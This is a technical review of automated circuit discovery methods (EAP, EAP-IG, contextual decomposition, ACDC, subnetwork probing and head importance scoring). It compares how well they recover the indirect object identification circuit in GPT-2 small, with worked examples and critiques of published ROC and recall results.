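EAP takes its gradients on the clean run, before anything has been patched. At that point H and G are the same model, so the divergence between them is zero. This is the lowest value it can take, so its derivative is zero for every token. The backward pass multiplies all earlier gradients by these zeros, so every edge scores exactly zero. ACDC doesn't have this problem because it patches the model and measures the resulting divergence.

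Syed and colleagues therefore used each task's own metric, which for IOI is the logit difference. The adapted head importance formula has the same weakness, because it also takes its gradient at the clean activations.

#### How close the estimates come to real patching

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the measured effects of patching on one task, docstring completion, in which a four-layer, attention-only transformer predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The model is small enough to patch every edge individually, which they thought would take too much computation on GPT-2 small.

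The two sets of scores agreed only weakly. A straight line fitted to them had an R² of 0.27, meaning that one set accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The line's slope was 0.531, which they read as a sign that attribution patching makes an edge look about twice as important as it is.

The slope and R² aren't enough to tell whether attribution patching's estimates are too large on the whole. The slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the spreads are almost equal. Swapping the axes would give a slope of about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that attribution patching makes edges look half as important as they are. The low R² does show that there is a lot of scatter.

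The evidence of overestimation is better for particular edges. For several outliers, Syed and colleagues moved the edge's activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The logit difference curved below the straight line that EAP assumes, so EAP predicted too large a rise. These edges all started at the token or position embeddings, and Syed and colleagues suspected that weighted averages of embeddings are unusual inputs for the model.

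They also found that running ACDC on the subgraph EAP had kept improved recovery on the docstring task, and they recommended using the two methods in that order. ACDC can then remove edges that EAP overrated, but it can't restore edges that EAP discarded, so missed components are the more serious error. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two classes of failure in attribution patching and reported that both produce false negatives. They proposed a corrected version and a way to bound the probability that false negatives remain.

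### EAP with integrated gradients

A gradient can miss an important component when the model's response to it has levelled off. Suppose the logit difference is 3 × min(x, 1), where x is a head's output. If x is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, patching the head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and EAP's score are both zero.

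Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. They borrowed the idea from integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each input token or pixel contributes to a model's output. Their score for an edge from u to v is

$$(z_u'-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\!\left(z'+\frac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

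The first factor, the corrupted output of u minus its clean output, is the same as in EAP. The sum averages m gradients with respect to the input of v. The symbols z and z′ without a subscript are the token embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts, so the method blends the two prompts at the start of the model and lets every later layer compute as usual. Hanna and colleagues use the negative of the task metric as the loss L. The change of sign doesn't affect the ranking, which uses absolute values.

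For IOI, their corrupted prompts replace only the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". The other embeddings are the same in both prompts, so the blend affects only that position. With m = 5, the model runs on embeddings that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% "John", with "Sally" making up the rest. The 100% run is the clean prompt, and it is the only run when m = 1, so the method is then identical to EAP.

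If x moves in proportion to the blend in the example above, its five values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 3 at the first two and zero at the others, so it averages 1.2. Multiplying this by the change in x, −2, gives a score of −2.4, which is close to the true effect of −3 and gets closer with more steps.

The table adds two more made-up cases. In the second, the logit difference is 3 × max(x − 1, 0), which is steep at the clean end and flat at the corrupted end. In the third, it is 3 × min(x + y, 1), where x and y are the outputs of two redundant heads, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The last column uses a simpler score that averages only the clean and corrupted gradients, which Hanna and colleagues also tested.

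| Case | Measured effect of patching x | EAP | EAP-IG, 5 steps | Average of clean and corrupted gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at the clean end | −3 | 0 | −2.4 | −3 |
| Steep at the clean end | −3 | −6 | −3.6 | −3 |
| Two redundant heads | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

EAP misses the head in the first case and doubles its effect in the second. The third case is an OR gate like the one on which ACDC and subnetwork probing each kept only one head. A method that scores each head by its own patching effect would give both heads zero and could drop both. EAP-IG gives each head −1.2 because it corrupts both together as it blends the prompts. This is a less accurate estimate of each head's patching effect but arguably a better guide to the circuit. GPT-2 small's backup name movers are a harder test because blending one name may not activate them.

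The comparisons with real patching on GPT-2 small are similarly mixed. Hanna and colleagues patched every edge on six tasks, including IOI. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the measured effects on every task, always higher than EAP's. On most tasks EAP-IG also had a smaller average error, but the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. Across the full ranking of edges, EAP agreed with patching better than EAP-IG did. EAP-IG's top edges overlapped with patching's more than EAP's did only in lists of fewer than about 50 edges.

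#### The number of steps and the choice of metric

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG with 2 to 50 steps on three tasks. With two steps, it found a poor circuit for one task, in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year. With three or more, the circuits were about equally good on all three tasks, and the researchers chose five to leave a margin. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps. They suggest that EAP-IG needs fewer because it may not require an accurate integral to rank the edges well, and because a clean prompt and its corrupted version are closer together than, for example, a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline.

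EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because the model's output on a blended prompt differs from its clean output and the gradient is therefore generally not zero. With five steps, only the last, which uses the clean prompt, has a zero gradient.

#### Turning edge scores into a circuit

Taking the top k edges often leaves some heads with no path to the output. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by building the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, they add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit, until the circuit has the required number of edges. Every head added this way can reach the output, but some may still have no connection to the input.

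That happened to EAP on subject–verb agreement, where the model continues phrases such as "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. After Hanna and colleagues removed all disconnected heads, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP.

#### Different methods under one name

"EAP with integrated gradients" can refer to several calculations. Hanna and colleagues blend the prompts' embeddings. Marks and colleagues blend the outputs of internal components, which they must do one layer at a time, so their method is slower. The AutoCircuit library blends all the components' outputs at once. In a comparison across the six tasks, the embedding version did about as well as the layer-by-layer version and did better than AutoCircuit's on every task except IOI.

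Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, used another version on Mamba, a recurrent language model. They ran the model with every edge partly patched, at evenly spaced strengths from no patching to full patching, and averaged the resulting scores. They say 5 to 10 steps are usually enough. Their range includes the fully corrupted end, which Hanna and colleagues' formula leaves out.

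Averaging the clean and corrupted gradients was the strongest of the simpler alternatives, and EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. Readers therefore can't compare an IOI result labelled EAP-IG with another unless they know which activations were blended and over how many steps.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues introduced contextual decomposition in 2018 to measure how much chosen words contributed to the output of an LSTM, an older type of language network. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to transformers and used it to find circuits.

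The method writes every activation x as a sum, x = β + γ. The relevant part, β, comes from a chosen source, and the irrelevant part, γ, is everything else. To measure a head's influence, Hsu and colleagues set γ to the head's average output and β to its actual output minus that average. For IOI, they take the average over the ABC prompts, so removing β is the same as the mean ablation that Wang and colleagues used. They used 25 IOI prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it.

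Each later module receives a pair (β, γ) and must return a new pair that sums to its actual output. In general, the new β contains everything that depends only on the old β, and the new γ contains the rest.

#### The rule for linear layers

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b, the bias. The products Wβ and Wγ are easy to assign, but the bias belongs to neither. CD-T divides it in proportion to their sizes:

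$$\beta_{\text{out}}=W\beta+\frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta|+|W\gamma|}\,b,\qquad \gamma_{\text{out}}=W\gamma+\frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta|+|W\gamma|}\,b$$

Suppose that at one index Wβ is 3, Wγ is 1 and the bias is 2. The relevant part gets three quarters of the bias and becomes 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The irrelevant part gets the other quarter and becomes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. They add up to 6, the layer's actual output, and the relevant part is still three times the size of the irrelevant one.

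#### The rules for attention

A head's queries, keys and values are all linear functions of its input, so the rule above splits each of them. Write these splits as q, k and v with the subscripts β and γ, and let d be the length of the key vectors. CD-T then splits the attention scores A, the attention weights P and the head's output Z:

$$A_\beta=\frac{k_\beta^{\top}q_\beta}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad A_\gamma=\frac{(k_\beta+k_\gamma)^{\top}(q_\beta+q_\gamma)}{\sqrt{d}}-A_\beta$$

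$$P_\beta=\text{softmax}(A_\beta),\qquad P_\gamma=\text{softmax}(A_\beta+A_\gamma)-P_\beta$$

$$Z_\beta=P_\beta v_\beta,\qquad Z_\gamma=(P_\beta+P_\gamma)(v_\beta+v_\gamma)-Z_\beta$$

Each line computes the relevant part from only the relevant parts, and the irrelevant part is the remainder. A final linear step mixes Z into the residual stream. In a model such as GPT-2, a mask also hides later positions before each softmax.

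#### The recursive search

CD-T builds a circuit backwards from the output, as ACDC does, but it selects heads and not edges:

1. Start with the model's output as the only target.
2. For each head upstream of the targets, split its output into β and γ, push the split forward through the network, and measure how relevant the head is to the targets.
3. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit.
4. Remove any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance, and repeat until no removal helps.
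5. Stop if the circuit performs almost as well as the full model, or no better than in the last round. Otherwise, make the newly selected heads the targets and return to step 2.

When the target is the output, the relevance is usually the task metric computed on the relevant part of the logits. When the targets are other heads, Hsu and colleagues use the ratio of the sizes of the two parts, added up over all targets:

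$$R(s,T)=\sum_{t\in T}\frac{\lVert\beta_t\rVert_1}{\lVert\gamma_t\rVert_1}$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. A target consisting only of the example pair, 4.5 and 1.5, would have a relevance of 3. The ratio has no sign, so a head that works against a target can score as highly as one that helps it. Hsu and colleagues see this as an advantage for finding heads such as the negative name movers.

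The equations don't determine the cut-off in step 3, and Hsu and colleagues tried keeping between the top 1% and the top 10% of heads in each round. They also divide each score by the average for its layer, because relevance scores from different layers can differ in scale for purely numerical reasons. Each split takes about as much compute as one forward pass, and each round needs one split per candidate head, so CD-T makes more passes than the gradient methods do. The measured influence of one head on another combines all direct and indirect routes. CD-T can also examine a head at one token position at a time, which matches how Wang and colleagues defined the original circuit.

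#### Is the decomposition exact?

Hsu and colleagues contrast CD-T with the approximations in EAP and EAP-IG, and describe their own equations as having "no approximations". This is correct in the sense that β and γ add up to the model's actual activation at every step. But each attention rule defines γ as the remainder, so they would add up for any choice of β. The exact sum therefore doesn't show that β measures the source head's influence, which is what circuit discovery requires.

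The rule for splitting the bias between β and γ is a convention. Giving the whole bias to γ in the earlier example would produce 3 and 3, which also add up to 6, but the relevance ratio would fall from 3 to 1. Hsu and colleagues also adjust the split to keep the calculation from becoming unstable over many layers. When β and γ have opposite signs at an index, they set one to zero and give the other the total, so a split of 4.5 and −0.5 would become 4 and 0, or 0 and 4.

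The softmax rule raises a larger problem. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, "Mary" and "John", with attention scores of 2 and 0, which give actual weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the source head has no influence on these scores, the relevant part of each score is zero. Softmax turns two zeros into weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the relevant part of the attention pattern is far from zero even though the source head had no effect. The irrelevant parts are 0.38 and −0.38, so the relevant and irrelevant parts still add up to the actual weights.

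This causes no error if the source has no influence on the values either, because the rule for Z multiplies the relevant weights by the relevant values. But the same multiplication causes a different error when the source acts only on the query. Suppose now that the source head is the sole reason for the score of 2, so that both scores would be zero without it, and let the values be 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John". The head outputs 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 with the source and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 without it, so ablation would attribute the full 0.76 to the source. Under the CD-T rules, however, the relevant parts of the keys and values are both zero, so CD-T attributes none of the output to the source and counts all 0.76 as irrelevant.

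According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers in this way, by changing their queries at the final "to". Hsu and colleagues still found heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 relevant to the name movers when they followed the hand analysis position by position. The rules allow this because a name mover can also attend to "to" itself, where the S-inhibition head's output enters the key and the value as well as the query. Through that route, CD-T measures how much of the S-inhibition head's output the name mover copies. It can therefore select the right head without measuring the effect that put the head in the reference circuit.

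## Recovery of edges: ROC results from 2023

Wang and colleagues published a list of heads and a diagram of the connections between head classes. These aren't detailed enough to test edge recovery, which requires labeling each of the 32,923 edges in ACDC's graph as in or out of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues made these labels in 2023 and used them to compare ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring. Later that year, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the same task.

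### How 26 heads became 1,041 edges

Conmy and colleagues started from the class diagram. For each arrow between two classes, they connected every head in the first class to every head in the second, through the inputs the diagram indicates. The arrow from the four S-inhibition heads to the three name movers enters through the queries, giving 4 × 3 = 12 edges. The arrow from the four induction heads to the four S-inhibition heads enters through keys and values, giving 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. They then added all connections between these heads and the MLPs, the inputs and the outputs.

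The key has 1,041 edges, or 3.2% of the graph. Conmy and colleagues report only this total, so the breakdown below is a reconstruction. It combines their description with code from *Ioi official*, a documentation page of the AutoCircuit library, that lists the connections between classes. The breakdown adds up to 1,041 if the key also contains one direct edge from the embeddings to the output.

| Type of edge | Number | Share of the key |
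|---|---|---|
| An MLP at one end or both | 780 | 75% |
| One head to another | 124 | 12% |
| Inside a head, from its input to its query, key or value | 78 | 7% |
| Token embeddings to a head | 45 | 4% |
| A head to the output | 13 | 1% |
| Embeddings to the output | 1 | 0.1% |

Only 124 edges describe how the heads affect one another, which is what Wang and colleagues mostly studied. The MLP edges are included because their path patching let information flow through the MLPs, which amounts to including every MLP along the way. The AutoCircuit page says that Wang and colleagues didn't study these edges in detail and that most are probably unimportant, and it offers an alternative key that keeps only the first MLP. By the same reconstruction, 693 of the 1,041 edges involve a later MLP and not the first, yet Wang and colleagues found that removing any single later MLP did little harm.

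The backup name movers, which do little in the intact model, also inflate the number of edges in the key. About a third of those edges (336) begin or end at one of these heads or lie inside one, and many of them are also MLP edges.

### How a set of runs became a curve

Conmy and colleagues ran every method on the same 50 prompts and varied ACDC's threshold, the penalty in subnetwork probing and the number of components, k, that head importance keeps. The circuit from each setting is one point on the plot. Its true-positive rate is the share of the 1,041 key edges it includes, and its false-positive rate is the share of the other 31,882 edges it includes.

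The ACDC run that kept 443 edges could have a true-positive rate of at most 0.43, if all of those edges were in the key, and a false-positive rate of at most 0.014, if none were. Any circuit of that size therefore falls in the leftmost 1.4% of the plot, and the AUC mostly reflects much larger circuits.

The AUC also depends on how the curve is drawn from the points. ACDC runs at different thresholds don't always give nested circuits, so one run can be worse than another on both the true and false positive rates. Conmy and colleagues drew the curve through the Pareto frontier, the runs that no other run beat on both rates, and left the rest as loose points. This helps ACDC and subnetwork probing, because choosing the best runs requires knowing the correct circuit, which a researcher studying a new task wouldn't know.

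Drawing a staircase between points lowers the AUC. A method that returned a single random circuit with half of all edges would have a point at (0.5, 0.5) and an area under the staircase of 0.25, not the 0.5 expected of a random method. This effect shrinks as a method gets more points. Head importance has a point for every k, so its AUC drops little, while ACDC and subnetwork probing have only as many points as the settings tried. An AUC slightly below 0.5 for either of those two therefore doesn't prove that it did worse than chance.

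### The scores on IOI

Conmy and colleagues ran the comparison with two metrics and two kinds of ablation. The AUCs for IOI edges are:

| Metric | Removed activations become | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | corrupted values | **0.869** | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference | corrupted values | 0.589 | 0.707 | **0.836** |
| KL divergence | zeros | 0.539 | 0.486 | **0.792** |
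| Logit difference | zeros | 0.447 | 0.393 | **0.836** |

On IOI, ACDC has the highest AUC only with KL divergence and corrupted activations, the setting that Conmy and colleagues used for their main results. In that setting it also had the highest AUC on two of the other four tasks. They called it the best algorithm overall, but wrote that it was not robust and failed in some settings. Changing only the metric lowers ACDC's AUC on IOI by 0.28 and moves it from first place to last. Changing only the ablation lowers its AUC by 0.33.

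The drop with the logit difference fits the weakness described earlier, that a search can raise the value far above the full model's by deleting edges that lower it. The drop with zeros probably occurs because Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts, which change only the names. Zeros remove everything, so a search that uses them also keeps edges that the model needs for any sentence, and those edges count as mistakes under the key.

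Zeros sometimes work better than corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues tested two small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. With the task's own metric, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly using zeros (AUC 1.000), but reached only 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted activations. A researcher studying a new task has no known circuit to check which setting works.

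#### What counts as a high score

A hypothetical method that keeps all 12 MLPs and adds whole heads in random order would have an AUC of about 0.66, even though it uses no information about which heads matter. Edges with an MLP at one end make up 75% of the answer key but only about 10% of the graph, so the method would pick up edges in the key faster than other edges. With half of the heads added, it would include on average 51% of the key's edges and 28% of the rest.

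ACDC falls below 0.66 in three of the four settings, and subnetwork probing does so in two. Part of the gap may come from the staircase, but the scores are not evidence that either method was finding the right heads in those settings. Even subnetwork probing's score of 0.707 with the logit difference is only slightly better than keeping the MLPs and guessing the heads.

Suppose a method selects exactly the 26 heads and all the MLPs, then counts every edge between them, as Conmy and colleagues did for subnetwork probing. The circuit would have 1,848 edges, including all 1,041 in the key and 807 others. Its AUC would be 0.97, even if the ROC curve were a staircase through that single point. Selecting nodes instead of edges therefore limits the score only slightly. Subnetwork probing reached only 0.823 and head importance 0.789, so both must have ranked some of the wrong components highly.

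### Two unexplained results for head importance

Head importance appears to be the steadiest method, with AUCs from 0.789 to 0.836 across the four settings, but two features of its results make this consistency hard to trust.

It shouldn't have a KL score at all. The KL divergence has zero gradient on the clean run, so every component should score zero, as with EAP, and normalizing by layer would divide zero by zero.

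Conmy and colleagues report an AUC of 0.789 without explaining how they got a ranking. The README of their code, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, names the script that launched the runs but doesn't describe the calculation. They may have taken the gradient at a point other than the clean run, so that the KL divergence wasn't at its minimum. Or the scores may come from rounding error. Computers often return a tiny number where the exact answer is zero, and dividing by the layer's norm would scale these numbers up until they looked like ordinary scores. The ranking would then be close to arbitrary. The 0.789 and 0.792 in the table are poor evidence about head importance until someone establishes which calculation produced them.

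The logit-difference results have a different problem. Their AUCs match to three decimals with corrupted and zero baselines on all five tasks, at both the edge and head levels. On IOI, for example, the edge-level AUC is 0.836 with either baseline. Changing the baseline should generally change the scores and the ranking, and different rankings are very unlikely to produce ten matching AUCs by chance.

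The most likely explanation is that both sets of results come from the same scores, either because the zero-ablation option never reached the code that computes the scores or because the same results were entered in both tables. If so, one of the two 0.836 values is mislabeled, and the results aren't evidence that head importance is insensitive to the choice of ablation.

The comparison with the other methods is less affected, because 0.836 is higher than all four logit-difference scores of ACDC and subnetwork probing, whichever ablation it belongs to. Head importance with the logit difference needs only a simple gradient calculation, and on this test it came within 0.033 of ACDC's best result.

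### Edge attribution patching against ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on IOI, Greater-Than (the year-range task), and docstring completion. For each task, they plotted ROC curves for EAP with the task's own metric, ACDC with the same metric, and ACDC with KL divergence. In the published version, from 2024, they identify the right-hand plot as IOI and report that EAP had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on docstring completion.

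"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" gives no AUC for the IOI curve, so its result only ranks edge attribution patching (EAP) above ACDC. If its ACDC curve with KL divergence had the same AUC as in Conmy and colleagues' experiments, 0.869, then EAP's AUC would be higher than that, but the paper doesn't report whether the ACDC AUCs matched.

EAP's success is surprising because its estimates agreed only weakly with real patching on the docstring task. But with the logit difference as the metric, EAP has advantages that don't depend on accurate estimates. It ranks edges by absolute score, so an edge that strongly lowers the logit difference ranks as high as one that strongly raises it, whereas ACDC deletes edges that lower it. EAP also ranks all the edges at once, so its results don't depend on the order of deletions, as ACDC's do, and its ROC curve has a point for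 every circuit size. If Syed and colleagues joined the points with the same staircase, EAP would lose almost no area under the curve.

The EAP preprint concluded that EAP outperformed all earlier methods, on the grounds that ACDC had already outperformed head importance and subnetwork probing. On IOI, ACDC outperformed both only with KL divergence and corrupted activations. With the logit difference, which EAP uses, head importance scored 0.836 and ACDC 0.589.

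Head importance is also the method most similar to EAP. Conmy and colleagues point out that their head importance formula is the same as attribution patching apart from the absolute value. The main differences are that EAP scores edges while head importance scores components, and that head importance normalizes by layer. Comparing the two, both with the logit difference, would show how much scoring edges helps, but Syed and colleagues didn't plot this comparison.

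#### The scores of individual edges

Syed and colleagues found that EAP's signed scores for edges in the reference circuit had a mean of −0.0094 and a standard deviation of 0.1403. For all other edges, the mean was 0.0001 and the standard deviation 0.0083, about 17 times smaller. Only six edges outside the reference circuit had scores above 0.25 or below −0.25. A score of 0.25 is about 6% of the full model's logit difference of 4.11 on Conmy and colleagues' prompts.

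This suggests that EAP's highest-scoring edges are mostly right. That matters more to a researcher than the AUC, because a circuit small enough to study comes from the top of the ranking. But Syed and colleagues don't report how many reference edges lie beyond the same limits, so precision can't be calculated from the six mistakes.

Because the scores of the 1,041 reference edges have a standard deviation of 0.1403, at most about 330 of them can lie beyond ±0.25. At least two thirds therefore lie closer to zero, in the same range as nearly all the wrong edges. Syed and colleagues used a lower cut-off of 0.077 to draw their IOI circuit, and the count of six does not include mistakes between 0.077 and 0.25.

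Many reference edges may have low scores because they have little effect. EAP can also give low scores to edges that matter, and the histogram doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Edges that nobody tested one by one

Wang and colleagues did not measure most of the edges in the key individually. For example, the key marks the edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of backup name mover 11.9 as correct because the diagram connects their classes. If that edge has no effect, a method that correctly omits it gets a false negative. A method also gets a false positive for finding an important edge that Wang and colleagues overlooked.

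Conmy and colleagues expect that hand-found circuits include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones, and write that this limits the conclusions from their ROC tests. In those tests, leaving out a reference edge lowers the true-positive rate by 1/1,041, while adding a wrong one raises the false-positive rate by only 1/31,882. A method can therefore add about 30 wrong edges for every reference edge it finds and still move along the diagonal, where a random method would be.

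A high AUC doesn't show that a circuit behaves like the full model. Hanna and colleagues treat that as a separate question from how much the circuit overlaps with a reference circuit. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* criticizes earlier tests of discovery algorithms for using published circuits as ground truth without considering how much the measured quality of those circuits depends on the experimental set-up.

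On IOI, a method is more likely to agree with Wang and colleagues if it also uses the logit difference and ABC prompts. A method that uses another kind of ablation and finds different edges would get a low score, even if its circuit described GPT-2 small equally well.

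## Recovery of heads: ROC results and a side-by-side run from 2026

ACDC selects edges, but subnetwork probing, head importance scoring and CD-T select whole components. Conmy and colleagues therefore repeated their 2023 comparison with nodes as the unit, and Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on attention heads alone. Both used ROC curves. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on the same task with their library, CircuitKIT, and counted the reference heads near the top of each method's ranking. CD-T did best in Hsu and colleagues' test and worst in the 2026 count.

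### Counting nodes instead of edges

A perfect choice of heads gets a perfect score on a node test but still produces false positives on an edge test. A node test also gives each head the same weight as each MLP. On an edge test, how a method treats the 12 MLPs can affect its score more than how it treats the 26 heads, because edges with an MLP at one end make up three quarters of the edge key.

ACDC pays for the change. A stray edge adds 1/31,882 to its false-positive rate on the edge test. On a node test, the same edge can bring in a whole head, and one wrong head out of 118 adds 1/118, which is 270 times as much. Conmy and colleagues consider the node test fairer to subnetwork probing and head importance and less appropriate for ACDC. Their node-level AUCs for IOI are:

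| Metric | Removed activations become | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | corrupted values | **0.880** | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| Logit difference | corrupted values | 0.777 | **0.797** | 0.728 |
| KL divergence | zeros | 0.458 | 0.605 | **0.671** |
| Logit difference | zeros | 0.424 | 0.479 | **0.728** |

Subnetwork probing scores higher on nodes than on edges in all four settings, by 0.02 to 0.12, as one would expect if the edge test had been unfair to it. Head importance scores lower on nodes than on edges in all four, by 0.11 or 0.12. With the logit difference and corrupted activations, it has the highest AUC of the three methods on edges and the lowest on nodes. This drop is an exception to Conmy and colleagues' description of the node results as broadly similar to the edge results, and they don't explain it. One possible reason is that head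 importance scores a head's query, key and value separately, so it can keep one without the other two, and a node test may give no credit for that precision.

ACDC keeps its lead with KL divergence and corrupted activations, even though the node test is supposed to be harder for it. With the logit difference and corrupted activations, its score rises by 0.19 from the edge test to the node test. ACDC deletes any edge that lowers the logit difference, so it can remove many of a head's edges and still keep the head. This reduces its true positives on the edge test but not on the node test. When zeros replace the corrupted activations, ACDC scores below 0.5 on both metrics. The staircase that joins the ROC points may partly explain these low scores, but neither is evidence that ACDC found the right heads.

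The other scores are hard to judge because Conmy and colleagues don't say what counts as a node. If the nodes are whole heads and MLPs, the answer key contains the 26 reference heads and all 12 MLPs, or 38 of the 156 nodes. A method that kept every MLP and then added heads in random order would have an AUC of about 0.66. If each head's output, query, key and value are separate nodes, the same method would score about 0.55. Head importance with KL divergence scores 0.67, about the same as this method under the first definition. The doubts about its KL scores on the edge test apply here too.

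ACDC and subnetwork probing both score well above either baseline when they use corrupted activations. It is less certain which of the two is better. ACDC's AUC is 0.038 higher with KL divergence, and subnetwork probing's is 0.020 higher with the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues give no error bars for these AUCs, which all come from 50 prompts with one template.

### CD-T against EAP and ACDC

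Hsu and colleagues posted their paper in July 2024 and last revised it in March 2025. They ran CD-T on 25 IOI prompts from mixed templates, searched only among the 144 heads, and scored the results against the list of 26 heads. Because that list has no MLPs, a random ranking would have an AUC of 0.5, so their scores can't be compared directly with the node AUCs above.

They compared CD-T with EAP and ACDC, both run at the node level. ACDC used KL divergence, its better metric on IOI. They left out EAP-IG because it performs about as well as EAP on these tasks and takes longer. They also left out pruning methods, partly on the grounds that ACDC had already outperformed them. On IOI nodes, that is true with KL divergence but not with the logit difference.

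The main result from Hsu and colleagues is an average AUC of 97% for CD-T over IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. They show the separate AUCs only as dots on a plot, so the exact IOI figures for the three methods aren't available. CD-T must have scored at least 0.895 on IOI, because otherwise the average would round to less than 97% even with a perfect 1 on the other two tasks. Hsu and colleagues describe EAP as slightly worse than CD-T on IOI and Greater-Than, and ACDC as no better than the other methods on any task.

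Each point on CD-T's ROC curve comes from a different cut-off. The strictest keeps one or two heads per round and the loosest keeps about 14, so CD-T needs at least two rounds to find all 26 heads. Hsu and colleagues don't describe how they joined the points or continued the curve past the loosest cut-off, and a different rule would give a different AUC.

#### Head 11.0 or head 11.10

The appendix by Hsu and colleagues lists the 26 heads in the key. The list includes head 11.0, which isn't in the circuit Wang and colleagues found, and leaves out 11.10, which is. This is probably a misprint, because the same appendix names 11.10 as one of the negative name movers that CD-T finds in its first round, and credits that description to Wang and colleagues.

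If the mistake is also in the code that computed the scores, it would affect them slightly. Suppose a method ranked all 26 correct heads first, with 11.10 at the top and 11.0 at the bottom of the full ranking. With the wrong key, 143 of the 3,068 pairs of reference and other heads would be in the wrong order, and the AUC would fall from 1 to 0.953, the largest drop possible for a perfect ranking. The error would affect all three methods, but it would lower the AUC more for a method that ranks 11.10 highly, as CD-T apparently does.

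### Six methods and their top 15 nodes

Seth and colleagues compared six methods on GPT-2 small, using 256 IOI prompts for discovery and 256 for evaluation. Four of the methods were ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and CD-T. The fifth, EAP-GP, changes the path that EAP-IG takes between the clean and corrupted prompts, which is a straight line. Its path starts at the clean prompt and at each step follows the gradient that brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt. The sixth, IBCircuit, trains a soft mask over the components, as subnetwork probing does, but it penalizes the information that passes through the mask and uses no corrupted prompts.

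The 2026 run compared each method's 15 highest-scoring nodes, out of 156 heads and MLPs, with 15 reference heads. Multiplying the reported recall by 15 gives the number of reference heads the method found. The table also gives two measures of how well each method's circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

| Method | Reference heads in the top 15 | Recall | Patching score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
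| EAP-GP | 10 | 0.67 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| EAP | 9 | 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.33 | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.13 | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.00 | 0.894 | 1.000 |

Fifteen nodes drawn at random would include 15 × 15/156 = 1.4 reference heads on average. The three gradient methods recover far more than that. IBCircuit's five heads are also better than chance, since fewer than 1% of random draws would include five or more. ACDC's two heads are no better than chance, since 44% of random draws would include at least two. CD-T recovers none, but so would about one random draw in five, so its result isn't clearly worse than chance.

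The differences among the gradient methods are too small to rank them. EAP-GP found one more head than EAP and EAP-IG, and Seth and colleagues used a single random seed. EAP-IG found the same number of heads as EAP despite its extra gradient steps.

#### Which 15 heads

This reference set has only 15 heads, 11 fewer than the list of 26, and leaving out the negative name movers would remove only two. Seth and colleagues mark the 15 on a diagram of the model but don't list them in the text.

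They report that ACDC collected "a full row at layer 10". If that means all 12 heads in the layer, ACDC must have selected the six that are on the list of 26: 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.7 and 10.10. It got credit for only two heads in total, so at least four of those six must be missing from the key of 15. Against the full list, ACDC would have found at least six heads, compared with 2.5 for a random draw. This shows how much the count depends on the key, but it wouldn't make the result good, since choosing an entire layer shows no ability to tell its heads apart.

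The same problem could affect EAP and EAP-IG. The top 15 for each method contained nine reference heads, one MLP and five others. Both methods rank by absolute score, so those five could include the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, which have a strong effect on the logit difference. These two heads would count as correct on the list of 26.

### The patching and ablation scores describe larger circuits

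Both behaviour scores use the same formula. Let $y_{\text{clean}}$ and $y_{\text{corrupt}}$ be the full model's logit difference on clean and corrupted prompts, and let $y_{\text{circuit}}$ be the logit difference when only the circuit is working normally. The score is

$$F=\frac{y_{\text{circuit}}-y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}}-y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit fully recovers the model's logit difference, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts. Everything outside the circuit is set to its values on the corrupted prompts for the patching score and to zero for the ablation score.

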